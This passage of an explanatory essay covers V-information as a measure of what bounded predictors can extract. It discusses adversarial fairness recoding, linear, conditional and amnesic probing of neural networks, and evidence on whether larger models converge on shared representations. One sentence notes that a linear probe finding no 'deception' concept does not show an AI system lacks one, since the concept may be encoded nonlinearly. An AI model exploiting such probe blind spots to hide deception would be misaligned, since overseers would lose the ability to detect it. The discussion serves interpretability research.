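Even a single network can change its abstractions during training. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of eight, using a table of the probabilities with which one symbol follows another. Each sequence had a new random table, which the network saw with the entries for some symbols removed. The network could read the visible probabilities directly but had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, a step that the program generating the data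 never performs. The networks learned to use the visible entries first and to estimate the missing ones later. A network whose training had stopped early would have lacked the second skill, despite having the same architecture and the same kind of data.

### Hiding an attribute from one kind of predictor

When learners differ in kind as well as in size, one may extract none of the information that another extracts easily. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with a method for making automated decisions fairer, which recodes data about people so that a decision-making program can't use a sensitive attribute such as sex or age. One network recodes the data while an adversary tries to predict the attribute from the result, and training rewards the first network for making the adversary fail.

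In the terms of their theory, this training minimises the V-information from the recoded data to the attribute, where V is the adversary's family of predictors. Xu and colleagues tested whether the protection held against other families. They used three standard datasets:

- Adult, where the sensitive attribute was sex;
- German Credit, where it was age;
- Heritage Health, where it was one of 18 combinations of age and sex.

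One family of predictors took a weighted vote among the training examples closest to the new case. The other two were small neural networks, one with two layers and the other with three. For each pair of families, the researchers trained the recoding against one and attacked it with the other. An attacker usually extracted the least from data recoded to resist its own family.

In one case, they trained the recoding against the voting family and then attacked it with the two-layer network. The groups looked evenly mixed in a two-dimensional picture of the recoded data, but the network could still rank a random pair of people, one from each group, correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

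The attribute was therefore still present in Shannon's sense, since otherwise no attacker could have beaten chance. Training against a larger family that contains all three would close these leaks if it succeeded, but it would give no guarantee against predictors outside that family.

### Probes are bounded observers

Researchers often study what a network represents by training a probe, a small predictor that tries to read some property from the network's internal activations. For a language model, the property might be whether a word is a noun. Like any other observer, a probe has a predictive family, so its failure shows only that predictors in that family could not read the property. For example, if a linear probe finds no sign of a concept like "deception" in an AI system, the system may still represent the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

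A stronger probe has the opposite problem, because it may compute something that the network never computed. Suppose someone probes a layer for A ⊕ B, the exclusive-or of two independent random bits.

| What the layer contains | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer | Has the network computed A ⊕ B here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ⊕ B as a separate value | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| A and B as separate values | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
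| A alone | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |

Each probe gives the same result for two layers that contain different information. For the linear probe, these are the last two layers, one of which contains everything needed to find the answer. For the stronger probe, they are the first two, only one of which contains the answer itself.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for using the best-performing probe available, because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information between the activations and the property. They also noted that, by the data processing inequality, a network's representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Mutual information therefore can't show what the network has contributed.

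V-information can, because processing may increase it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Probing*, measured how much a layer adds for a given family of probes that already has some baseline, such as the identity of each word:

I_V(baseline and layer → property) − I_V(baseline → property).

With this measure, they found that information about parts of speech was accessible in deeper layers than earlier methods had suggested. The result still depends on which family of probes is used, but the measure separates what the layer adds from what the baseline already supplied.

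Neither approach shows that the network uses the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a language model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and seeing how the predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. Like the fairness method, this removal method only stops linear probes from reading the property. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, later layers may be recovering the property nonlinearly.

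If the same linear probe for a property works on both a small and a large model, that is evidence that the property is easy to read from both. If it works on only one, the other may lack the property or may store it differently.

### Are larger models becoming more alike?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether different models treat the same inputs as similar. More capable vision models resembled one another more than weaker ones did. The paper also compared vision models given pictures with language models given only the captions. The better the language model, the more the captions it treated as similar matched the pictures the vision model treated as similar. The paper proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical representation of reality, partly because larger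 models can reach solutions that smaller ones can't.

The trend supports Wentworth's claim, but the overlap was small. The best scores between language and vision models were about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Other comparisons across model sizes give less support to the idea that learners converge. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2021) found that image classifiers of different widths and depths often had similar layers, but that very large networks also developed long runs of nearly identical layers whose content differed from network to network. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) found that a vision model's size had almost no effect on how well it matched human judgements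 of similarity, whereas its training data and objective mattered much more. This is evidence against the idea that scale alone leads to human concepts.

Some of the apparent convergence may also come from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even without real resemblance. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still overlapped significantly in which inputs they represented as close neighbours.

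The remaining agreement between models could come from similar training data or architectures rather than from the structure of the world. Current models learn from photographs, text and code that people made, which reflect human interests and the scales people notice, and many share an architecture. Agreement between models trained on very different measurements of the same systems would be better evidence that the structure of the world is the cause, especially if their architectures also differed.

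Similarity scores also give most weight to whatever a network represents most strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, trained networks to compute several features equally well and found that they represented the simple features more strongly than the complex ones. Suppose two networks each represent their inputs along 100 independent directions, and the 20 directions they share carry 95% of the variance. A linear map from one to the other then explains 95% of the variance, even though the other 80 directions are unrelated.

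Comparisons between small and large models are also biased towards easy information. Anything the two share must be something the small model could extract, so their agreement cannot show what happens to patterns that are too hard for it. Two large models might both learn such a pattern, or each might find a different part of it. A better test would add a pattern of known difficulty, such as the parity of a few hidden bits, to otherwise ordinary data. It would have to check for the parity directly, because a network that had learned the parity and one that had missed it could still look almost identical by an overall similarity score.
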